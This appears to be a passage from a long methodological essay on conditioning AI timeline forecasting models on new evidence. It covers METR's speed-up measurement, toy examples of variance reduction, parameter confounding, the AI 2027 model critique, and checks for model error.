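In the toy model, D is the distance to the milestone in OOMs and g is the growth in OOMs per year. The growth measurement changed the probabilities of g = 0.5, 1 and 2 from 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 to 0.069, 0.621 and 0.310. The variance of g falls by 36% on a log scale but by only 15% on a linear scale, where the difference between 1 and 2 is twice the difference between 0.5 and 1. The forecaster should therefore state which scale they used. The median of g stays at 1, and the distribution of D doesn't change.

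Conditioning can also increase a parameter's variance. In the three-value example for METR's measurement, the probabilities of speed-ups of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7 went from 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 to 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12. The variance of the logarithm of the speed-up rose by about 70% because the evidence moved probability from the most likely value to the less likely ones. The median speed-up moved from 1.1 to 1.3, so the measurement was informative, but a reader who saw only the variance reduction of −0.7 might conclude that it wasn't.

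Small reductions in a parameter's variance may be noise. For a roughly normal parameter, a variance estimated from n equally weighted draws has a relative standard error of about √(2 ÷ n). With an effective sample size of 100, that is 14%, so a reduction of 10% could easily arise by chance. The more parameters a model has, the more likely it is that at least one will show such a reduction by chance, and the AI Futures Model had 33 in February, by METR's count. To see how large chance reductions can get, the forecaster can shuffle the weights among the draws, recalculate every reduction, and repeat this a thousand times.

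### How a second observation links two parameters

Now suppose the forecaster also uses the fact that the milestone did not arrive in the first two years. Of the nine combinations in the toy model, only D = 4 with g = 2 arrives that early. Removing it and rescaling the others gives these probabilities, rounded to three places:

| | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 4 | 0.026 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.256 |
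| D = 8 | 0.026 | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0.372 |
| D = 16 | 0.026 | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0.372 |
| Total | 0.077 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 1 |

The chance of arrival within 8 years falls from 0.747 to 0.718, because the removed combination was the fastest.

D and g were independent before this step, so the chance of g = 2 was 0.31 whatever the distance. It is still 0.31 if D is 8 or 16, but it is now zero if D is 4. If the milestone later turns out to have been close, then growth was not fast. The link arises because non-arrival rules out a short distance combined with fast growth, but leaves each of them possible without the other. The correlation between the logarithms of D and g rises from 0 to 0.23.

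The variance reductions, again on a log scale, show where the evidence went:

| Quantity | After the growth measurement | After adding non-arrival |
|---|---|---|
| g | 36% | 43% |
| D | 0% | 8% |
| D ÷ g, the arrival time | 15% | 40% |

Non-arrival narrows g and D only slightly, but it narrows their ratio, D/g, much more. As a more extreme example, suppose nobody had measured growth, but the milestone had arrived after exactly 8 years. The combinations that fit are D = 4 with g = 0.5, D = 8 with g = 1, and D = 16 with g = 2, so the ratio is certain. But g has the same three probabilities as in the prior, so its variance doesn't fall at all, and the variance of D falls by only 25%. A table that reported only single parameters would make this very strong evidence look almost useless.

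With dozens of parameters, the forecaster can't guess every ratio or sum that might matter. If the priors are independent, the forecaster can find the weighted sum whose variance fell most by dividing each parameter by its prior standard deviation, calculating the posterior covariance matrix and taking the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The eigenvector's entries are the weights. For parameters on a log scale, a sum with one positive and one negative weight corresponds to a ratio.

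### Parameters that can stand in for one another

Real timeline models contain many such combinations. For each of six important parameters, the next table gives the most useful observation and another parameter that could produce a similar result:

| Parameter | Observation that informs it | What can mimic it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | Disclosed training runs, chip counts | Faster algorithmic progress |
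| Algorithmic progress | Fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Faster growth of compute, if training runs are secret |
| Level required for the milestone | Non-arrival, and uplift as AI gets closer | A different growth rate |
| Shape of the horizon trend | Several successive doubling times on one set of tasks | AI speeding up research, or a new training method |
| Research taste | Tests of how well AI chooses experiments | Coding uplift, or more compute for experiments |
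| Diminishing returns | Software progress compared with research effort over many years | A larger or smaller penalty for working in parallel |

Compute and algorithmic progress can stand in for each other because effective compute is their product.

The row on research taste matters for the November filter because the same measured speed-up can lead to different futures depending on its source. In the AI Futures Model, software progress is proportional to taste multiplied by experiment throughput. Raising taste by half and throughput by a fifth makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and so does raising throughput by half and taste by a fifth. But a shortage of experiment compute limits how much more throughput coding AIs can provide, while better taste multiplies progress directly. A draw in which the measured speed-up comes from taste therefore tends to keep accelerating for longer. An independent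 test of AI's research taste would be more useful here than another measurement of the overall speed-up.

The level required for a milestone can be just as hard to separate from the speed of automation. METR's simpler timelines model calculates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do as

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v(ln C − ln H)))

where C is effective compute, H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. Suppose f is now one third. Then v(ln C − ln H) must equal −0.69, but many pairs of v and H satisfy this. METR's range for 1/v runs from 1.5 to 4.2. At the fast end, effective compute has to grow 2.8-fold for AI to do half of the tasks, and by 3.4 OOMs for it to do 99% of them. At the slow end it has to grow 18-fold and by 9.6 OOMs. A perfect measurement of today's automation would leave a range of six orders of magnitude in the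 distance to the milestone.

A second measurement distinguishes the two cases. METR assumes software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or thirteenfold together. At that rate, f rises from a third to a half in about five months at the fast end and fourteen at the slow end. The growth of uplift is therefore often more informative than its current level, though it is harder to measure.

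Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that growth data determine only the ratios of some parameters for diminishing returns, because the level of AI technology has no natural unit. During steady growth, the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort gives λ ÷ β, where λ measures how much progress rises with research effort and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

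The ratio can show whether progress will accelerate without showing how soon. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for a world in which AI does all AI research. If software quality is growing by 0.154 per month, equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the simple growth equation reaches infinity after

1 ÷ ((λ − β) × 0.154) = 16.7 months

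Infinity here marks the point where the equation stops being realistic. Halving both parameters keeps their ratio the same, so the fit to historical growth rates doesn't change, but the wait doubles to 33 months.

### Which parameters matter for the answer

Evidence about a parameter changes the forecast only if the forecast depends on that parameter. In the toy model's prior, the distance D accounts for 57% of the variance in the logarithm of the arrival time and g for 43%, but measuring early growth provides information only about g. A forecaster should therefore compare the parameters that the evidence narrows with those that most affect the forecast.

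Davidson's ranking of parameters comes from moving one at a time, so it can't show which pairs compensate for each other, and Epoch AI itself calls the analysis "superficial". The ranking is also based on effects on the length of takeoff, and a parameter can affect that differently from AGI's arrival date. Davidson notes in the full *Takeoff speeds report* that, for a fixed AGI requirement, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because weaker AI systems have done less to speed up research beforehand. Widening the effective FLOP gap lengthens takeoff and brings AGI forward. This effect can be large, since Open Philanthropy's summary of the report gives a plausible range for the gap of about 1 to 8 orders of magnitude.

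Tadepalli uses a more thorough method, the first-order Sobol index. A parameter's index is the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that parameter exactly. Unlike a one-at-a-time test, it averages over all the values that the other parameters might have. Tadepalli applied it to 200,000 draws of a model of whether AI progress can keep accelerating with no additional chips or staff. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws.

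Learning the rate of efficiency gains, meaning how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome. Learning the growth of research staff would remove 11%, and learning the growth of time horizons would remove almost none. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions, so removing it requires learning efficiency and other inputs together.

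The low score for time horizons applies only to Tadepalli's yes-or-no question. Acceleration requires both efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do to improve fast enough. Time horizons are evidence only about the range of tasks, which improves fast enough in 85% of the draws, so learning more about it rarely changes the answer. They could matter far more in a model that forecasts a date from the horizon trend.

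The two conditions are also linked, because Tadepalli divides both the growth of efficiency and the growth of the range of tasks by the growth of research staff. Slower staff growth therefore raises both ratios. If conditioning favours draws in which both conditions hold, it may do so partly by favouring draws with slower staff growth. The forecaster would see this only by checking staff growth as well as the two ratios.

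### Why the current time horizon hardly mattered

A model's equations can cause a measurement that looks important to have little effect on the forecast. In 2025, a critic claimed that the timelines model behind *AI 2027* responded very little to the length of task that AI could currently do. The simpler version of that model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. About 40–45% of its draws used a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the previous one.

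If the first doubling takes T months and each doubling shortens the next by a fraction a, then n doublings take

T ÷ a × (1 − (1 − a)^n) months

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T ÷ a. With the model's central values of 4.5 months and 10%, even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The following table calculates the wait for a horizon of ten working years, which was Lifland's central requirement for a superhuman coder:

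| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14 | 63 months | 35 months |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 72 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 22 | 99 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Under the superexponential trend, starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds only eight months to the wait, although the AI is 60 billion times worse by this measure. The full model then shortened all these waits further to account for AI's help with research.

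Another critic ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035. Lifland replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were very different results, and that early dates should stay similar if superexponential growth was possible. Lifland later conceded that the model behaved unreasonably for very low starting horizons. The group would have thought aggressive superexponential growth less likely with a much weaker AI, but the program used the same probability for every starting horizon.

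The critics were right about the superexponential draws, which determined the early part of the distribution. A realistic error, such as a factor of four, would have changed the dates in those draws by only about two months. But the critics overstated the problem for the model as a whole, because the draws with a constant doubling time did respond and the median moved by years. Lifland's concession also suggests a remedy, which is to make the prior chance of superexponential growth depend on the starting horizon.

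The original code also used the same 10% shortening in every superexponential draw, so conditioning could not update that value. The wait depends heavily on it. With 16 doublings to go, a shortening of 5% gives a wait of 50 months and one of 15% gives 28. If doublings had shortened by more than 10%, conditioning would have had to favour draws with a short initial doubling time instead, which would have been the wrong explanation. A later version added uncertainty about the shortening.

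AI Futures Project replaced the disputed model with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The shape of the trend remained decisive, as METR found that changing the corresponding parameter alone could move the new model's Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049.

The shape of the trend takes a long time to learn from data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the constant trend predicts 2.7 doublings in the first year and the superexponential trend predicts 2.9. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. A single measurement with that standard error, even if it exactly matched the superexponential prediction, would favour that trend by only 1.05 to one after one year and by about eight to one after two.

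Most of the evidence after two years would also disappear if the initial doubling time were uncertain. A constant doubling time of 3.3 months predicts the same number of doublings after two years as the superexponential trend, and only 0.7 doublings' difference after one year. But it reaches ten-year horizons 53 months after the start, while the superexponential trend reaches them after 37.

### How much early progress can reveal

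Most timeline models would give an exact arrival date if their parameters were known perfectly. Li and colleagues studied what happens if progress is partly random. In their model, AI improves in separate steps. Each step multiplies capability by a positive factor, and the average wait for the next step gets shorter as capability rises. The waits are random and memoryless, so a long wait so far doesn't make the next improvement more likely to come soon.

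The explosion time is the date at which capability reaches infinity. With every parameter known, and with improvements that each double capability, it is on average 19 months away, with a 5–95% range of about 10 to 32 months. This range never narrows relative to the average remaining time. When the average has fallen to 1.9 months, the range is still about 1 to 3.2 months. A forecaster can learn the parameters from early progress but can't remove the randomness in the waits for future improvements. If each improvement adds only 1% to capability, much of that randomness averages out, and the initial range narrows to 15.5–17.9 months.

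Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady growth with an error rate of 5% in each direction. They made the task unrealistically easy by assuming that the observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how fast progress would accelerate if it did.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the test | Average time left | 5–95% range of time left |
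|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

Detecting a weaker acceleration takes more improvements, but the number needed grows more slowly than the acceleration shrinks. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, then after k improvements it has risen by kℓ. The evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to (kℓ)², and summing over n waits gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³. The required n is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), so an acceleration one eighth as strong takes four times as many improvements to detect. An observer who must also estimate the initial rate would probably need about 59% more improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved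 this.

Very weak acceleration is the hardest to rule in or out, and it has a large effect on late dates. If the prior allows any strength of acceleration from zero upwards, some draws accelerate so slowly that their early histories are almost identical to steady growth. These draws get nearly the same likelihood as steady growth, so early data can't remove them. Among the cases that eventually explode in an illustrative prior based on published estimates, the median wait is 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% more than ten. The probability of a wait longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the average wait is infinite and an average arrival date would be meaningless, though medians and other quantiles are still usable.

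These results depend on strong assumptions: improvements are independent and never make AI worse, the strength of acceleration stays constant, and compute and data never run short. The table shows that the size of an improvement strongly affects the results, but nobody knows what real event corresponds to one improvement. Li and colleagues describe their dates as illustrations rather than forecasts.

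Delays also change the result. Li and colleagues show that capability never reaches infinity in finite time if AI can use each improvement in research only after a fixed delay. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still extremely fast. Since August, the AI Futures Model has simulated delays from training runs, so the percentages above don't carry over to it directly.

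METR identified a more practical limit for its own model. AI automated very little AI research before 2025, so older data contain almost no information about the feedback the model was built to forecast. This leaves less than two years of useful data for estimating the parameters that control the feedback.

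## Checking whether the model itself is wrong

Conditioning can't reject a model. The last step of the calculation rescales the weights so they add up to one, however small they were before. If every draw fits badly, the least bad draws get all the weight and the output looks like any other forecast.

The toy model's three growth rates predict 1, 2 and 4 OOMs of growth in two years. Suppose researchers measure 10 OOMs, again with a standard error of 1. Even the fastest rate's prediction is six standard errors too low, so its likelihood is about 15 in a billion. But the middle rate's likelihood is a million times smaller, so the fastest rate ends up with nearly all the probability. The effective sample size is 2,500 out of 10,000 draws, which most forecasters would consider adequate. The conditioned forecast puts arrival after 2, 4 or 8 years, but at the measured pace of 5 OOMs per year, the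 same distances would take 0.8, 1.6 or 3.2 years.

A filter with a tolerance of 1 OOM would have returned no draws, which is hard to overlook. With weights, the clearest warning that the model is wrong is the average likelihood before rescaling. Most programs discard this number, but forecasters should publish it.

The parameter values of the surviving runs can also suggest that the model is wrong. Here, all the surviving runs have the fastest growth rate that the prior allows. When surviving runs cluster at one end of a parameter's range, the forecaster should widen the range and run the model again. If the surviving runs move to the new end, the old limit was determining the forecast.

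### Compare the observation with the prior predictions

Before weighting any draws, the forecaster first adds a random measurement error to each draw's value and counts how many of the results are at least as extreme as the real observation. If only a few percent are, that is a reason to look further. If no draw comes close to the observation, the model can't produce it and conditioning is pointless.

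The error in METR's estimate affects this comparison. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a probability of less than 4% to a true speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, but the estimate can be that high even if the true speed-up is lower. In the earlier example with three possible speed-ups, 1.7 has a prior probability of only 4%. The chance of an estimate of 1.7 or more is about 9% with an error of 0.25 on the log scale, and 3% with the narrower error of 0.16.

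A model with many outputs will sometimes miss by chance. If a forecaster checks ten independent outputs, there is a one in three chance that at least one observed value falls in the top 4% of its forecast distribution. Chance is a weak explanation here because the forecasts were less than three months old, as Lifland and colleagues point out, and the other forecasters' distributions gave the observation an even lower probability.

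### Simulate the past

Next, the forecaster sets the model's start date several years in the past, enters only what people knew then, and compares each part of the simulated history with what actually happened. The model fails this check if one part is far off, or if a total is right only because errors in its parts cancel.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model and Davidson's model with what actually happened. Both models were close on spending and the price of computation, but they assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Cotra had warned at the time that this input was based on very little research.

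If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year. The retrospective puts the actual figure at 10.7-fold, a difference of 1.8 orders of magnitude after five years. A forecaster who conditioned such a model only on total effective compute would have favoured draws with unusually fast growth in spending, even though the modelers had got spending right. The posterior would have fitted the total but overestimated spending growth and underestimated algorithmic progress.

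### Predict an observation that the conditioning didn't use

A model can match the observation used to select its draws and still predict others badly, so the forecaster should hold back some data for testing. The surviving draws fail this test if a held-back observation falls in the tail of their predictions.

In the median surviving history of the filtered AI Futures Model, AI in September 2026 had the research taste of a median human researcher. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) has since tested this by giving AI models eight open-ended research problems and letting them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The score is a compute multiplier, so an AI that matches the best human attempt with half the experiment compute scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

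This is good evidence that the surviving draws are not absurd, and it partly answers the worry that they match Anthropic's speed by assuming unrealistically good research taste. But the test gives the AI a fixed problem, so it doesn't measure skill at choosing what to work on. The model's parameters also weren't completely independent of such evidence, because Lifland and Halstead drew on early results from an evaluation of research taste when setting them in August.

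Other held-out evidence is less favourable. Draws that pass only the November filter typically had a speed-up below 1.2 in May, which is lower than the group itself believes it was. Tadepalli finds a similar mismatch for computing power when comparing Anthropic's reported uplift with OpenAI's staff survey. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best AI, but OpenAI's researchers would give up only 30% of theirs to keep frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic.

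The best test uses data that nobody could have fitted the model to. If the speed-up was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, and the excess over one keeps growing exponentially, the speed-up will be about 2.3 in February 2027 and 3.5 in May 2027. A measurement of 2.3 in February, with an error of 0.25, would favour continued growth over a constant speed-up of 1.7 by only two to one, while a measurement of 3.5 in May would favour it by more than fifty to one. A group will learn far more from the result if it publishes the surviving draws' predictions for both months now than if it only explains the result afterwards.

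### Change the tolerance and the metric

The forecast should stabilize as the tolerance approaches the actual measurement error. If it keeps changing, or if a slightly narrower tolerance leaves no draws, the forecast date depends on the choice of tolerance. It can depend on the choice of metric in the same way.

*TasteVal* shows that the choice of metric can change the measured trend even when the underlying experiments are the same. Measured by the compute multiplier, the taste of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Sherburn measured taste by final performance, the trend had no break, and the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout. Over ten months, a doubling time of 3.0 months gives a tenfold increase, while one of 14.6 months gives an increase of 60%. A forecaster would therefore conclude that taste had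 begun to improve much faster only if they conditioned on the compute multiplier.

The multiplier is closer to what a timeline model needs, because taste in the model makes experiments more productive. But it can jump when scores barely change, if human experts need a lot of compute to gain the last few points. It is sensible to run the conditioning with both measures and publish both dates.

METR's measurement of Anthropic should be checked in a similar way. dprkay redrew the graph of AECI scores without trend lines, then for public models only and for Opus models only. Two of the unreleased models appear to be versions of public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Such pairs add data points but little independent evidence about the slope.

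### Change the structure

The last check takes the most work. The forecaster replaces a disputed equation, conditions the new version of the model on the same evidence, and compares the dates that the two versions forecast. If the dates differ greatly, the forecast depends largely on the choice of equation, which reweighting can't change.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026, on LessWrong) modifies the November model by splitting research taste into "transfer", the share of a small experiment's gain that remains at full scale, and "validity", how well the measured gain reflects real value. Companies can train AI on transfer because the results are numerical, but validity is harder to measure and so harder to train.

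If both skills improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as taste does in the AI Futures Model, AI that matches top experts arrives in June 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, such AI arrives in February 2029. METR's index is built from well-specified tasks, so it provides little evidence for choosing between these two versions. The 20-month difference therefore depends on a judgement about a skill that nobody measures well. The value of 0.5 is a guess, and the slower version still reaches the milestone within about two years.

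### An error term for the model

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed treating a model's own error as one more unknown:

observation = model output + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy is the gap that would remain with the best possible parameter values and perfect measurement. Because speed-ups multiply, the same equation applies to their logarithms.

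In the three-value example, the measurement is 1.7 with an error of 0.25. Suppose the discrepancy also has a standard deviation of 0.25. The combined error is then √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.35, and the probability of the draws at 1.7 falls from 12% to 7%. Allowing for the discrepancy makes the model's most surprising draws less probable, because error in the equations can now explain part of the gap between the slow draws and the measurement.

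However, the forecast doesn't simply return to the prior. The two errors are equally large, so each accounts for half of a draw's miss. The best estimate of the real speed-up is therefore about 1.37 for a draw at 1.1 and about 1.49 for a draw at 1.3. The simulated arrival dates in those draws are also wrong, because AI is helping more than it does in the simulation. To correct them, the forecaster has to decide whether the gap will stay the same, grow or shrink, and a single measurement isn't enough to tell which.

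Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, which adds an error term for flaws in the model, works well when there are many observations from conditions like those being predicted. Its main weakness for timelines is that there are few observations, and the period being predicted is unlike any before it. The error term still makes the forecast more honest, provided the forecaster applies it to future predictions and doesn't use it only to explain past misses.

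### Averaging over models

A forecaster with several candidate models can keep them all and weight them by how well each predicted the observation:

posterior probability of a model ∝ prior probability of the model × prior predictive probability of the observation

Model A gives the three speed-ups the priors already used, 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. Model B gives them equal probability. With the error of 0.25, B assigns the measurement 1.75 times as much probability as A. If the two models start with equal probability, B ends with 64%.

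| Treatment | Draws at 1.1 | Draws at 1.3 | Draws at 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, measurement error only | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Model A with a discrepancy term | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Average of A and B, starting level | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Most of the jump to 0.40 comes from including model B, because a factor of 1.75 is weak evidence. If B had started with a probability of 10%, the figure would be 0.19. Averaging also assumes one of the candidates is right. Five models built on the same research equations may share a flaw, and weighting them can't reveal it.

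### The 2025 critique of the *AI 2027* model

In mid-2025 a computational physicist reviewed the roughly 300 lines of code behind the *AI 2027* timelines forecast and published a very long critique. The critic objected that the forecast depended too little on AI's current time horizon and, more broadly, that the modelers had hardly tested their model against data.

One critic objected to the superexponential curve itself, which reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months and gives complex numbers for later dates. The critic accepted that a formula can be a useful approximation over a short period. But many curves grow faster than exponentially, and the critic saw no good evidence for this one.

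The program also fitted the past poorly. The version with a constant doubling time used a central value of 4.5 months, whereas METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 doubled about every seven months. Running the constant trend backwards for six years gives 16 doublings instead of about 10, so the simulated horizon for early 2019 is about 50 times too short. The curve with shrinking doubling times does better, giving 9 doublings before any allowance for AI's help with research. The project had also publicised a graph of a path that the program did not typically produce.

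A third objection was that one argument for faster-than-exponential growth, that companies now release models sooner after training them, is actually evidence against it. If two models came out 24 months apart, the first seven months after its training ended and the second one month after, then their training ended 30 months apart, and real progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

Lifland, replying also for Kokotajlo, conceded this point and agreed that the graph was misleading, and the project paid the critic a $500 bounty. Lifland also liked an analysis showing that the forecasts for RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, were inconsistent with the horizon trend. He thought it might be best to drop RE-Bench from the model. But he rejected a fit that capped RE-Bench scores at 0.5, because known solutions score 1.0.

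Their main disagreement was about method. Lifland argued that a forecaster should model important effects even without data on them, and that a flawed model is worth publishing if it is the least bad one available. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change the group's median, then added that the resulting changes plausibly would. The project replaced the model that December.

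Later data supported the model's predicted speed of progress more than its fit to past data. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026. That is 3.6 doublings from 15 minutes in early 2025, at roughly four months each, although METR changed its tasks in between. The modelers were right to trust the recent trend over the long-term one. Simulating the past can't show which part of the data will best predict later progress, even when it shows that an equation doesn't explain the data.

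Several of the objections no longer apply. The new model accounts for experiment compute and replaces fixed values with uncertain ones, and its uplift anchor depends less on the shape of the horizon trend. The complaint about validation still holds, because the new model has more parameters, many set by intuition, and there is very little data on the feedback that drives its results. Lifland had already accepted in 2025 that having so many free parameters was a reason for distrust.

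The good record of the *AI 2027* scenario is evidence for the forecasters' judgement more than for the simulation. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, and most others as too slow. But Kokotajlo has explained that the group set the scenario's dates using his own median and a crude early version of the model. The later modelling pushed his median to 2028, and the group left the scenario as it was.

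### What the project found after its November surprise

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had assigned the observation such a low probability. They considered different parameter values and changes to the equations. One of their leading candidate explanations concerned coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

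Davidson describes a three-stage loop in which AI speeds up its own development. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. If progress is faster than expected, at least one stage must be stronger than people thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up.

Davidson revised the first stage most. Capability had risen by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, which yielded more extra labour than he would have expected. In the AI Futures Model, this would mean the curves for coding automation or research taste are too shallow. The project's December 2025 rewrite had moved in this direction, since *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the new model's later dates in significant part to smaller speed-ups before full automation.

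He revised the second stage only slightly. Some algorithms may work only at large scale, in which case more labour would achieve little without larger training runs. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

A forecaster who doubts that AI caused the faster progress (the first stage) has to conclude that progress had become easier for other reasons (the third stage). These explanations lead to different futures, because only the AI explanation implies that AI's help will keep growing with its ability.

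A more mundane explanation is that the inputs were out of date. Halstead noted in August that the compute projections had not changed since the previous December, and that he had since come to expect more investment. Updating the inputs takes little work and should come before any change to the equations. If the new inputs raise the probability of the observation from 4% to 15%, for example, much less of the discrepancy is left to explain.

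A model can fit present data well and still be wrong. Until the group corrected the error in August, the program ignored the help that AI already gives to research. It still reproduced today's horizon perfectly, so comparing it with current data would not have exposed the mistake. In the earlier example, the error put the Automated Coder almost seven months too early with a speed-up of 1.2, and it would be more than sixteen months with a speed-up of 1.7.

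That mistake made the forecast too early, whereas the November observation suggested that the model was too slow. Correcting it may therefore have made the November miss slightly worse. A model can look sound because two errors offset each other, and fixing only one of them can then make its predictions less accurate.

### How far to trust the conditioned forecast

The model gives the observation a probability below 4%, but the chance that the model is wrong also depends on how probable the observation would be under a better one. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 20% chance that the equations were seriously wrong, and that better ones would have given the observation a probability of 25%. The chance that the equations are seriously wrong then rises to 61%, or to 41% if the forecaster replaces the 4% with the 9% that allows for measurement error. In both cases, the forecaster should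 take the possibility seriously without treating it as settled.

There is a reasonable case for using the surviving draws anyway, because AI forecasters have recently mostly underestimated progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054. Todd writes that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. If the AI Futures Model had the same bias, it gave its fast draws too little weight from the start, and the filter corrected this. The *TasteVal* result also supports one of the less plausible features of the surviving draws.

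The argument against the filter is that it relies on the part of the model with the least support. The modelers chose the parameters by thinking about typical histories. A draw in the top 4% combines several extreme values, and nobody checked whether the equations still make sense for that combination. These draws then determine the forecast for the months when feedback is strongest and data are scarcest. Mowshowitz notes that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the dates dramatically. He also thinks past predictive failures matter less than what happens next, but here the two are connected, because the same equations produce both the failed predictions and the forecast.

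The shift towards earlier dates is better supported than the specific month of February 2027. Simple extrapolations that don't use the surviving draws also moved earlier, and Davidson, who is less bullish than the AI Futures Project, updated strongly in the same direction. The month depends on an exact speed-up, one set of equations and a few hundred unusual draws. Until the model has predicted a later measurement not used to fit it, a forecaster should give the filtered distribution only part of the weight and keep slower models in the mixture.
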